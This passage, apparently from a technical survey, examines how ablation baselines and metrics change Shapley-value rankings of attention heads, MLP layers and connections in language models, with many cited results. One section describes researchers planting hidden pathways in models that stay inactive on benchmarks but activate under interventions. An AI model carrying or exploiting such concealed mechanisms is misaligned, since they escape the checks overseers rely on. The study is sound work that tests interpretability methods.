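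When the corrupted prompt replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, the average probability of the originally correct name was 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative head meant lowering the probability by at least 0.027. L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, so they did not detect it using probability, but they detected both negative heads using logit difference. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names instead, the average probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability but again detected both using logit difference.

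This is a denoising test, so it covers only the empty coalition. A full Shapley calculation by probability also includes coalitions where the correct name is likely, and in those a negative head can noticeably lower that probability. The head's Shapley value would probably be nonzero but too close to zero.

The metric also affected where the model seemed to store facts. For prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at one token at a time. They then divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the subject with another landmark, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they instead added random noise to the subject's token vectors, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect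 by probability, but the middle tokens did by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and generally advise against probability.

### Log-odds and the attention-head game

The log-odds of the correct answer compare it with all the alternatives at once:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{y\neq c}e^{z_y}$$

With two possible answers, the log-odds equal the logit difference, so the three-component model has the same Shapley values under both. With more answers, the log-odds depend on the logits of all of them, while the logit difference still depends on only two. In the example with "John", "Mary" and "the", the log-odds of "John" are −4.0, while the logit difference is 3.

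Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, used log-odds to study how attention heads interact in four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each layer is a separate game with eight players, each a group of heads that share keys and values, so there are 256 coalitions per layer. The paper reports that accuracy and raw logits distinguished poorly between coalitions, but gives no figures.

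To mask a head, Qu and colleagues multiply its raw attention scores by 0.00001 before the softmax. The scores become almost equal, so the head attends almost evenly to every available token and outputs the average of their value vectors. In Li and Janson's terms, this is a partial ablation because it removes the head's selective attention but keeps some information about which tokens are in the prompt.

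Qu and colleagues report Harsanyi dividends, the joint effects that the Shapley value splits equally among the members of each group. For two players, the dividend is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

Most dividends were close to zero, a few were large and positive, and some were negative. The paper interprets positive dividends as cooperation between heads and negative ones as competition.

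That interpretation depends on the metric. The three heads that add 3, 2 and 1 don't interact, so all their joint dividends are zero when measured by logit difference. When measured by accuracy, the two weaker heads have a joint dividend of 1, because without the strongest head the answer is right only when both are present. The group of all three has a dividend of −1, because the weaker pair is redundant when the strongest head is present. The accuracy threshold creates both of these dividends. This is a better argument for log-odds than accuracy's poor discrimination is, though an interaction measured in log-odds may still come from later layers rather than from the heads.

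The paper then used the dividends to adjust the models, reducing unusually high attention weights in every head outside the group with the largest dividend. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight text-classification tasks from 66.5% to 77.0%. Adjusting every head instead made performance on multiple-choice questions worse than leaving the model unchanged.

An appendix compares two ways of masking an attention head, making its attention nearly uniform or setting its output to zero. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's final accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks after the adjustment.

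| Task | Near-uniform attention | Output set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 72.29% | 72.04% |
| ARC-Easy | 94.21% | 93.86% |
| PIQA | 83.19% | 83.19% |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.29% | 87.29% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.40% | 86.40% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.81% | 77.64% |

The largest gap is 0.35 percentage points, and Qu and colleagues conclude that near-uniform attention is slightly better. The comparison provides little evidence about whether the two baselines give similar values for each head, because the adjustment depends only on which group has the largest dividend. Two very different sets of dividends could lead to the same group, or to groups that work equally well.

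### Correct labels or the model's own predictions

All these metrics need a target, which can be the correct answer or the intact model's prediction. KL divergence from the intact model is the usual way to score against its predictions. If $v$ is the negative of this divergence, $v(N)$ is 0 and every other coalition's value is 0 or less.

The two targets give harmful components opposite signs. Suppose the logit difference is 3 without a certain head and 2 with it. Measured against the correct label, the head's contribution is −1 by logit difference and −0.08 by loss. Its contribution by KL divergence from the intact model is +0.04, because restoring the head brings back the intact model's lower confidence. Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL divergence penalizes deviations in either direction, which stops harmful and helpful components from cancelling out. It also picks up changes in the output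 that may be unrelated to the task.

Li and Janson give the example of a model that computes a nearly optimal prediction and then adds noise that changes its answers without making them better or worse on average. The noise matters for explaining the model's behaviour but not its performance. They prefer to measure against the intact model's own predictions partly because estimates then need fewer examples. The model gives a probability for every possible next word, while ordinary text gives only one next word for each context.

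Scoring against the model's own answers also removes the accuracy floor in Huang's arithmetic task. The intact model gets a perfect score by definition, so there is a score to divide among the heads. The resulting Shapley values would explain how GPT-2 arrives at its wrong answers.

### Adding metrics and transforming them

By the additivity axiom, if a metric is a weighted sum of other metrics, a component's Shapley value for that metric is the same weighted sum of its Shapley values for the others. For example, overall accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, weighted by how common each class is. A filter that matters only for recognizing zebras can therefore have a high Shapley value for accuracy on zebras and a value near zero for overall accuracy across Inception-v3's 1,000 classes.

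Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters by how much they help an adversary, who makes tiny changes to an image so that the network assigns it to a randomly chosen wrong class. Their metric was the adversary's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images. Without a stopping rule, a filter's value is its credit for the adversary's success minus its credit for accuracy. The rank correlation between these values and the ordinary accuracy values was 0.3. This correlation is positive even though the metric subtracts accuracy, which suggests that the adversary relies on many of the filters that the network uses for correct answers. Zeroing out the top 16 filters cut the adversary's success from nearly 100% to 0.1% and accuracy from 74% to 67%.

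Additivity doesn't apply to a metric that takes a maximum. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) ranks attention heads by the damage their removal does on one family of tasks minus the largest damage it does on any other family. If this score were the characteristic function, its Shapley values would have to be calculated separately from those for each family, because the family with the largest damage can change from coalition to coalition. The paper instead calculates Shapley-style contributions from the log-probability of the reference answer, measured for all 31 nonempty subsets of the top five heads.

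Additivity also doesn't cover nonlinear transformations, even those that preserve the order of all the coalitions. The odds of the correct answer, $p_c/(1-p_c)$, are the exponential of the log-odds. In the three-component model under zero ablation, A and B each get a Shapley value of 1.5 and C gets 2 when the output is log-odds. When the output is odds, A and B each get 50.2 and C gets 47.0, so the ranking reverses. This happens because the exponential most enlarges differences at the top of the scale, including the gain from adding A or B last to complete the intact model.

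A reversal like this can happen only if one component is more useful in some coalitions and the other is more useful in others. The difference between two components' Shapley values is a weighted average, over all coalitions of the other components, of how much more the coalition is worth with one than with the other. If component $i$ is at least as useful as $j$ in every such comparison, no increasing transformation of $v$ can rank $j$ above $i$. Under mean ablation, B is more useful than C in every comparison, so C can at most tie with B, as it does when the metric is accuracy. Under zero ablation, C is worth more than A when each is alone, but A is worth more than C when B is present, so their ranking depends on which of these differences is larger under the chosen metric.

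Sun and colleagues use such a transformation when they score layers by the reciprocal of perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so its reciprocal is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. Suppose removing some layers raises LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 5.68 to 20. This change accounts for 72% of the fall in reciprocal perplexity between the full model and a uniform guess among 32,000 tokens, but only 15% of the rise in loss. Reciprocal perplexity therefore credits layers mostly for preventing damage to a model that still predicts well, which suits researchers who want to remove a few layers. Unlike with loss, values from two texts can't simply be averaged to get the values for both together.

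The effect of dividing by the intact model's score can depend on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a common measure of circuits, the percentage of the intact model's logit difference that remains after ablation. Dividing the average logit difference after ablation by the intact model's average gave the IOI circuit a lower score than averaging the percentages for each prompt, some of which reached tens of thousands of percent.

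Dividing the logit difference by the intact model's average only changes the units of the Shapley values. Dividing prompt by prompt instead weights each prompt by the inverse of its intact logit difference. Suppose two prompts have intact logit differences of 5 and 0.1, and a component has a Shapley value of 1 on each. Its normalized value is 39% by the ratio of averages and 510% by the average of ratios. The average of ratios is still a weighted sum of the per-prompt Shapley values, but the prompt on which the model was almost undecided gets 50 times the weight of the other.

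## Recorded cases where rankings change or hold

Most direct comparisons of baselines ablate one component at a time, which gives that component's marginal contribution when it joins last, or ablate everything outside one circuit, which gives the value of one coalition. These comparisons don't include full Shapley values under each baseline, so readers can only infer whether Shapley rankings would change.

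That inference is imprecise even when the baseline stays the same. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, zeroed random sets of filters in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 2,306 filters. They recorded the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other class. The sum of the filters' separate effects had an average correlation with the measured result of 0.52 when they zeroed 10% of the filters, and 0.38 when they zeroed 15%. Shapley values depend mostly on networks missing far more components, where separate effects would probably predict the result even less well.

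### One component at a time

Li and Janson tested six baselines on IOI by ablating the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time. The table gives each baseline's average loss, measured by KL divergence, and how closely its ranking matches the one from counterfactual ablation.

| Baseline | Average loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean over the original prompts | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
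| Mean over prompts with random names | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |

As a rough conversion, if the two sets of scores are jointly normal after rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.590 means that two randomly chosen components swap order about 29% of the time. The figure is about 18% for 0.825 and 13% for 0.907.

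Zero ablation probably differs from the other rules because it removes the part of a component's output that is the same on every IOI prompt, which the other rules mostly preserve. Li and Janson did leave each component's output unchanged at the padding token that opens every prompt, so damage at that position can't explain the low correlation.

Two baselines can rank components similarly but produce very different losses. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 89% of the loss under counterfactual ablation, but the average loss under optimal ablation was only 12% of the counterfactual average. The components with the largest counterfactual losses must therefore have far smaller losses under optimal ablation. If this pattern held across coalitions, the two baselines would give similar Shapley rankings but very different shares.

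Counterfactual ablation is a reference point here, not ground truth, since it misses any component that responds only to the sentence template. Li and Janson report averages and correlations instead of scores for individual heads, so their results don't show which heads change rank. A rank correlation also counts a swap between two unimportant components as much as a swap near the top of the ranking.

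### Constant outputs

A small 2026 experiment on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B produced a reversal for one head. The experimenter trained a second network to describe the residual stream after layer 12 as a combination of features, each active for a particular kind of text. One feature was active at the second occurrence of a word or phrase. The table shows how that feature's activity changed when the experimenter ablated four heads in that layer.

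| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Head 3 looks like the main source of the feature under zero ablation, but none of the four heads supports it under mean ablation.

Park and colleagues' division of an output into an average and a deviation explains why the two baselines give different results for head 3. If the feature's original activity is scaled to 100, it is 107 when the head writes its average output and 43 when the head writes zero. The head's variation therefore contributes −7 and its average output contributes 64, so the head's apparent support for the feature, a total of 57, comes entirely from its average output.

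In the same experiment, ablating head 6 lowered a different feature, active in parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both baselines. Replacing the head's average with zero had almost no effect on that feature, so nearly all of the drop came from removing the head's variation around its average.

These percentages come from one layer of one model, on artificial word sequences, and the experimenter didn't try resampling. They also describe a feature inside the model, not its answers. They are good evidence that a constant baseline can reverse a conclusion about one head, but they don't measure how often this happens.

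Miller and colleagues found a cleaner example in a network whose algorithm they knew. The software tool Tracr translates short programs into the weights of tiny transformers. One such program outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The connection from the input to the model's only active attention head carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every string. Replacing its content with that from another string therefore changes nothing, so the connection is a null player when the players are connections. Replacing the content with zeros breaks the program, which makes the same connection necessary.

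The difference had already skewed an evaluation. Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which used or approximated replacement from another input, but graded the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires. None of the methods recovered that circuit completely. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit that replacement from another input requires, all three recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components, so the baseline may not account for the whole improvement.

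### Replacements that point to a wrong answer

Miller and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated every component outside the circuit and recovered 87% of the intact model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test, replacing the means with outputs from single prompts containing three unrelated names. This is counterfactual ablation, although they call it resample ablation. The recovered share was systematically lower. The difference was highly significant when they ablated whole components (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated individual connections.

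Both baselines preserve the sentence template, so the template can't explain the gap. The baselines differ in the names. Averaging over many prompts blends the names together, while a single prompt supplies specific names that don't appear in the original sentence.

The number of prompts in the average mattered too, and the recovered share rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more. The calculation that compared resampling with mean ablation suggests why. With the average of $m$ independent outputs as the replacement, the expected squared change in an output of variance $\sigma^2$ is

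$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)$$

This is $2\sigma^2$ for a single prompt, $1.14\sigma^2$ for seven and $1.01\sigma^2$ for 100. Wang and colleagues averaged about seven prompts for each sentence template, so their baseline was much closer to a true mean than to a single replacement.

The choice of players also had a large effect. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of components, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median recovered share was well over 100%. Adding the rest of the network to the circuit lowers the logit difference when the share is above 100% and raises it when the share is below 100%. The sign of the rest of the network's joint contribution therefore depended on how they ran the test.

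The effect of misleading replacements is clearest in a task where Pythia-2.8B had to choose whether an athlete played football, baseball or basketball. When the whole model was mean-ablated, its accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When its outputs were replaced with those from a matched prompt, accuracy was 0%, because the athlete in that prompt always played a different sport.

A circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for this task also scored 0% when activations from matched prompts replaced those outside the circuit, but it scored far higher when mean activations replaced them. The whole circuit therefore adds no accuracy to the empty coalition under counterfactual ablation. It could still be useful, because those researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every part needed to state it.

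Miller and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in a four-layer transformer that completes documentation for Python functions. When they ablated the connections outside its known circuit, the circuit performed significantly better if they replaced those connections' outputs with their means than if they used outputs from prompts with other variable names.

### Information that a replacement leaves in place

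Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the same groups of connections under three baselines in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five words again, and the model must produce the target.

Bayat Makou and colleagues built one set of prompts from words in each of four frequency bands, plus a mixed control set, and searched for a circuit for each set. All the circuits for a model shared a core of connections, and each circuit also had connections that appeared in no other. The researchers added these band-specific connections to the core, ablated everything else, and measured the gain in accuracy. The table gives the gain in percentage points, first on the set the connections came from and then on the other sets.

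| Pythia model | Counterfactual | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 | 11.5 / 9.9 |
| 160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 12.7 / 12.7 | 40.1 / 38.6 |
| 410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 36.1 / 29.3 |
| 1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 42.7 / 35.8 |
| 1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 |

Each number is the joint marginal contribution of a group of connections to one coalition. In the smallest model, the sign of this contribution depends on the baseline. Adding the same connections to the same core raises accuracy by 12.2 points under counterfactual ablation but lowers it by 11.5 points under zero ablation.

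Some of the differences come from the prompts. The counterfactual prompt changes only the five repeated words near the end, so at all earlier positions an ablated connection carries the same information as in the intact model, including information about the target word. Zero and mean ablation both remove that information. In Pythia-410M, the shared core alone was right 51.4% of the time under counterfactual ablation, but no more than 0.5% of the time under mean ablation. The search for circuits had also used counterfactual ablation, so it selected connections that work well under that method.

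Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the band-specific connections help their own band more than the others. Under counterfactual ablation, the connections helped their own band by roughly 2 to 3 points more, a statistically significant advantage in all five models. The advantage almost vanished under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation, so the researchers attribute it to the ablation method rather than to real specialization.

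The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Under zero ablation, the three largest models got almost every prompt wrong, so no advantage could appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points, larger than under counterfactual ablation, but too variable to be statistically significant. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added a band of very rare words, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three repetitions for every model, with p-values of 0.041 in two of them. The paper treats these extra tests as exploratory, and they do not settle the question of specialization.

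Random noise can also leave information in place. Li and Janson added noise to the subject's token vectors to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned when they restored a few layers. They then replaced the noise with an optimized constant, which contains no information about the subject. The correct answer's average probability was 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

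The constant separated the layers much more sharply than noise did. Li and Janson restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. The best group with the constant recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the best group with noise recovered 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson trained the constants to maximise the restored layers' recovery, which favours high scores, so the low scores for the middle layers are more convincing than the high scores elsewhere.

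### Rankings that survive a change of baseline

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports the strongest agreement. The paper identifies circuits for six tasks in five language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, then removes each circuit and measures accuracy on each task, giving 180 combinations. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the search method.

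The paper's main findings also held. Removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers damaged other tasks about as much as its own. Removing a circuit of neurons damaged its own task more than other tasks. The average difference was 29 points under zero ablation and 36 under mean ablation with one search method, and 27 and 31 respectively with the other.

Small differences were less stable. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the paper compares the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing other tasks' circuits. With one search method, switching from zero to mean ablation moved Qwen3-4B from the largest difference of the five models (2.7 points) to the smallest (0.4), and Llama-3.2-3B from the smallest (−0.6) to the largest (2.9). For neuron circuits, the paper measures necessity, which is the damage beyond that from removing a random set of the same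 size, as a share of the original accuracy. With the other search method, necessity fell in two Llama models, from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

The correlation of 0.97 compares whole circuits across tasks and models, so it could be high even if the baselines ranked the components within a circuit differently. The search methods also make agreement more likely, because they normally leave out components with constant outputs, on which zero and mean ablation are most likely to disagree. Both methods multiply the difference between a component's outputs on the original prompt and on an altered one by an estimate of how much that difference matters, so a component with a constant output scores zero.

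Shah and colleagues provide limited evidence that rankings hold when the ablation rule changes. Their method, COAR, ablates thousands of random sets of components and fits one score per component, so that the sum of the scores predicts the model's output. They mostly use zero ablation and report that the method also works with other rules. COAR can therefore predict the effects of each rule from scores fitted to that rule, but scores fitted to different rules could still rank the components differently.

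Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, compared groups of heads at both ends of the range of coalition sizes. They searched Llama-3.2-3B for heads that help it classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, and found a circuit of about 52 of the model's 672 heads. They compared this circuit with three groups of the same size: heads whose scores were close to zero, heads that pushed the model towards wrong labels, and random heads from outside the circuit.

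The first test ablated all heads outside the chosen group, and the second ablated only the chosen group. The table gives the share of the intact model's accuracy that remained in the first test and the share lost in the second, averaged over Indonesian and four related languages.

| Group | Kept alone, mean | Kept alone, zero | Removed, mean | Removed, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 90.9% | 64.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
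| Scores near zero | 62.1% | 69.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Towards wrong labels | 61.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% | 9.0% |
| Random | 62.2% | 52.0% | 3.1% | −1.8% |

Removing one group from the intact model left the network nearly complete, and both baselines ranked the four groups in the same order. Keeping only one group removed over 90% of the heads, and the circuit then ranked first under mean ablation but second under zero ablation.

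Most of that reversal came from one language, Buginese. There, the heads with scores near zero kept 93% of the intact accuracy under zero ablation, while the circuit kept 59%. Averaged over the other four languages, the circuit kept slightly more, 65% against 64%.

The circuit's large lead under mean ablation partly results from how Nur'aini and colleagues chose it. They dropped heads from an initial selection based on how well the remaining ones performed in these same two tests under mean ablation. They did not use zero ablation to choose the heads, so it is the more independent check. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit stayed first in both tests under both baselines, but its lead over random heads when each set was kept alone shrank from 27 points under mean ablation to 2 under zero ablation.

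## What would justify a choice of baseline

Shapley's axioms hold for every baseline, so researchers have to justify their choice of baseline by what they want to know. They disagree about whether that leads to one correct baseline.

### Whether one baseline is correct

Li and Janson argue for optimal ablation by asking how well the model could have performed, at best, without a component. Optimal ablation has the smallest loss gap of any total ablation, so they conclude that it gives the "unique" answer.

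Li and Janson's conclusion follows from their question, but some researchers ask a different one. If a backup can fully replace a component, the model could do just as well without that component, and a loss gap of zero is correct. That zero would mislead someone who wants to know which of the two the model normally uses. Li and Janson's question also suits whole coalitions better than individual Shapley values, because it implies new constants for every coalition, so adding one component also changes the constants that replace those still ablated.

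Miller and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, writing that "the ablation partly determines the task." Beyond a few obvious requirements, such as ablating connections to test a circuit made of connections, they think there is often no clearly correct method. For the IOI task, they suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that decision for granted.

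A commenter on the work of Miller and colleagues replied that any question has a correct ablation if one asks it clearly enough. For example, zero ablation would be correct for asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues agreed that this was the point they had been trying to make.

A clear question narrows the choice of baseline but may not settle it. Another reader pointed out that means over ordinary web text should also reveal the mechanism that determines the name. The researcher's question therefore rules out means over IOI prompts but still allows at least two baselines. Even "from scratch" is ambiguous, because zero ablation can give a component different Shapley values in two equivalent versions of the same model.

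Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using outputs from another prompt in most cases, mainly because the researcher can change one property of the input while holding the others fixed. They add that this tends to keep the network closer to its normal states than zero or mean ablation does. Zhang and Nanda also favour corrupted prompts that look like ordinary ones.

Li and Janson object that a matched prompt leaves some information in place. Researchers can choose the pair for that reason, but they would then be wrong to present the result as the component's total importance. Li and Janson also support optimal ablation by citing its close agreement with counterfactual ablation, the method they criticize, which makes sense only if counterfactual ablation is at least roughly right.

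In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that explain predictions by input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour, because different baselines answer different questions. They consider it a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or claim that their values are canonical. But a researcher can avoid both mistakes and still choose a baseline that doesn't answer her question.

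### Matching the baseline to the purpose

If someone plans to alter the network, the baseline for a component should match the state it will have after the change. An engineer who plans to delete a head should therefore use zero ablation, or mean ablation if she will also add the head's average output to the block's bias.

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, without removing any weights. In *IMPQ*, Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues (2025) treat the layers of a language model as players that have 4-bit weights when present and 2-bit weights when absent. They use the Shapley values to decide which layers get 4 bits and which get 2. Every coalition, including the empty one with every layer at 2 bits, is therefore a network that someone could deploy.

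Zhao and colleagues justify their baseline differently, arguing that removing whole layers damages the model so badly that the Shapley estimates become noisy. Low noise is a weak justification by itself, since a baseline that barely changed the network would give even less noisy estimates. A more important reason is that a layer's value measured by deleting it may be a poor guide to its value measured by storing it less precisely.

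The method produced compressed models that performed much better than those from several alternatives. For Gemma-2-2B at just over 2 bits per weight, perplexity was 234, compared with more than 1,100 for two of the alternatives. But the alternatives score each layer in isolation, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the baseline from the benefit of considering coalitions.

*All for 1-Bit* adapts this game to a budget of one bit per weight. The method approximates each weight matrix by a product of two matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1, with scaling factors. The inner dimension determines how much storage the layer needs. A present layer keeps its original inner dimension, while an absent one has a dimension small enough to meet the one-bit budget. The characteristic function is the average loss on sample text, so a higher value means a worse model. A layer's score is the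 average increase in loss when that layer shrinks.

Layers with higher scores then get more of the storage. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, using Shapley values to allocate storage across and within layers lowered perplexity from 30.5 to 24.2. The missing state matches the deployed one closely but not exactly. Total storage is fixed, so giving one layer more than the one-bit budget means giving another less, but the game never includes a layer below that budget.

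The best baseline for finding components that handle particular information is usually a matched prompt that changes only that information. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Using an Italian version as the baseline would locate components that track the language, while using "The Louvre is in" would locate those that deal with the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate those that determine which fact to recall. They advise narrow changes when searching for components and a wide range of changes when confirming a proposed circuit.

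To measure the effect of losing all information about the input, a researcher needs a total ablation. Optimal ablation is suited to measuring the smallest loss that must result. Resample ablation is better for finding out what the model normally relies on, because it is less likely to activate a backup, though its values include damage from misleading replacements. Mean ablation is easier to compute and can roughly approximate either one.

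Whether zero is a suitable baseline depends on what it means for the quantity being replaced. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that solve physical equations, illustrates this with input features. In a model of heat, zero means no heat, but in a model of fluid moving through a porous material, zero permeability blocks the flow, so the paper recommends a mean baseline there. Among model components, zero is a plausible "off" value for a ReLU neuron but not for an attention head.

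### Checks that could count against a baseline

One way to check a baseline is to compute Shapley values for a model whose algorithm is already known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers that implement known circuits but have weights and activations similar to those of ordinary trained models, which makes them more realistic than the tiny transformers that Tracr compiles from programs. Large Shapley values for components that the known algorithm never uses would count against the baseline.

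But the expected values mustn't depend on a baseline. In the Tracr model that calculates the proportion of "x"s, the baseline determines whether one connection is necessary, so the result under one baseline can't show that the result under another is wrong. A better test is a component like D, the tense marker, which gets half the credit under mean ablation although tense never affects the answer. A researcher who wants to credit only components whose variation affects the answer should count that against mean ablation.

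In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted a different kind of component, hidden pathways, in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt but can become active when an intervention pushes later layers outside their normal range. Liu and Chen altered the residual stream to change the model's choice of verb or pronoun, then switched the pathways off to see whether the change depended on them.

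They didn't calculate Shapley values, but their pathways could be the players in a Shapley calculation. Since the pathways do nothing on real prompts, a nonzero Shapley value would show that the ablations had activated a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen's results also cast doubt on another common check, whether the replaced activations look normal. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score AI outputs, warns that zero ablation pushes activations outside their normal distribution and advises reading its results alongside a measure of divergence. Liu and Chen tested whether such measures could identify successful interventions that depended on a hidden pathway. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance, two measures of distance from normal activations scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and at most 0.62 on the other task.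 On the pronoun task, the interventions that used hidden pathways tended to be closer to normal than the others.

A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to its range on normal prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways produced abnormal activity in individual neurons, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. As Grant and colleagues argue, a large distance can also be harmless, so a distance check can be a reason to run further tests but isn't enough to accept or reject a baseline.

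Optimized replacements need particular care. Liu and Chen also trained interventions to change the answer in models with hidden pathways. When those pathways produced abnormal activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions on the pronoun task got most of their effect from the pathways. Optimal ablation instead tries to preserve the model's predictions, but it could exploit unusual pathways in a similar way. How often this happens in unaltered models is less clear. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on abnormal activity in individual neurons, compared with about 30% for one restricted type of trained intervention on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B.

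The score of the fully ablated network can also reveal problems. If the replacements are independent of the input and the players block every route from input to output, accuracy can't exceed that of the best fixed guess. A higher score means information about the input still reaches the output, perhaps along a route that isn't among the players.

A useful reference for loss is a model that gives every token the same probability. With RoBERTa's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that model's loss would be 10.8. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated 90% of RoBERTa's attention outputs, the loss was higher than this with both the mean and random-token baselines. Shapley values computed with either baseline would therefore give components some credit for preventing confident errors that the ablation caused.

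Finally, a researcher can repeat the calculation with a second baseline. Agreement is informative only if the two baselines really differ. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena, and compared the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation. The correlation between the drops was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but 0.541 in GPT-2. The paper's explanation is that mean activations in the five models were so close to zero that the two baselines were almost the same, while GPT-2's means often differ significantly from zero.

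*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which proposes a way to find backup heads, makes a more demanding comparison by repeating its ranking of GPT-2 small's heads on IOI with four baselines, which are zeros, means, resampled outputs, and random values with the same mean and spread as the originals. The method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four, while ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. Individual heads could still have changed rank without much effect on the method's score. A component's own rank matters more for conclusions about that component alone. In *Beyond Importance*, for example, GPT-2 small's first MLP layer ranked first among 24 groups of components on a factual-recall task under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapped outputs.

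### Separating disagreement from sampling noise

Two baselines may also produce different rankings because the estimates are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish between variation due to a limited set of prompts and the effects of changing the method. For each prompt, they measured the exact effect of replacing the content of each connection in GPT-2 small, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect.

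With that much variation, an average over 100 independent prompts would have a standard error of about 5%. This is precise enough to identify connections with large effects, but not to reliably order those whose effects differ by only a few percent. The problem gets worse when a method keeps only connections above some threshold. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each one. On average across models and tasks, two such circuits shared only 56.1% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. These searches used fast approximations whose standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so exact measurements might be more stable.

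Their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the Greater-Than task show why this matters when comparing baselines. The search found 28 connections with mean ablation and 16 with matched prompts, with an overlap of 0.571. Circuits from redrawn datasets overlap by about the same amount on average. The overlap also equals 16/28, which means that all 16 connections were among the 28, so the two circuits differed in size but didn't conflict.

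Other choices had larger effects on the same task. Using a separate mean for each position gave 33 connections, only 14 of which were among the 28. With matched prompts, scoring each connection by its median effect across prompts instead of the sum gave 10 connections, only 3 of which were among the 28.

For Shapley values, the noise can come from the sampled orders, the prompts and any random replacements. A researcher can estimate it by repeating the calculation with the same baseline on new samples. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the correlations between repeated estimates under baselines A and B. If the true values under the two baselines were perfectly correlated and the errors were independent, the expected correlation between their estimates would be about

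$$\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}$$

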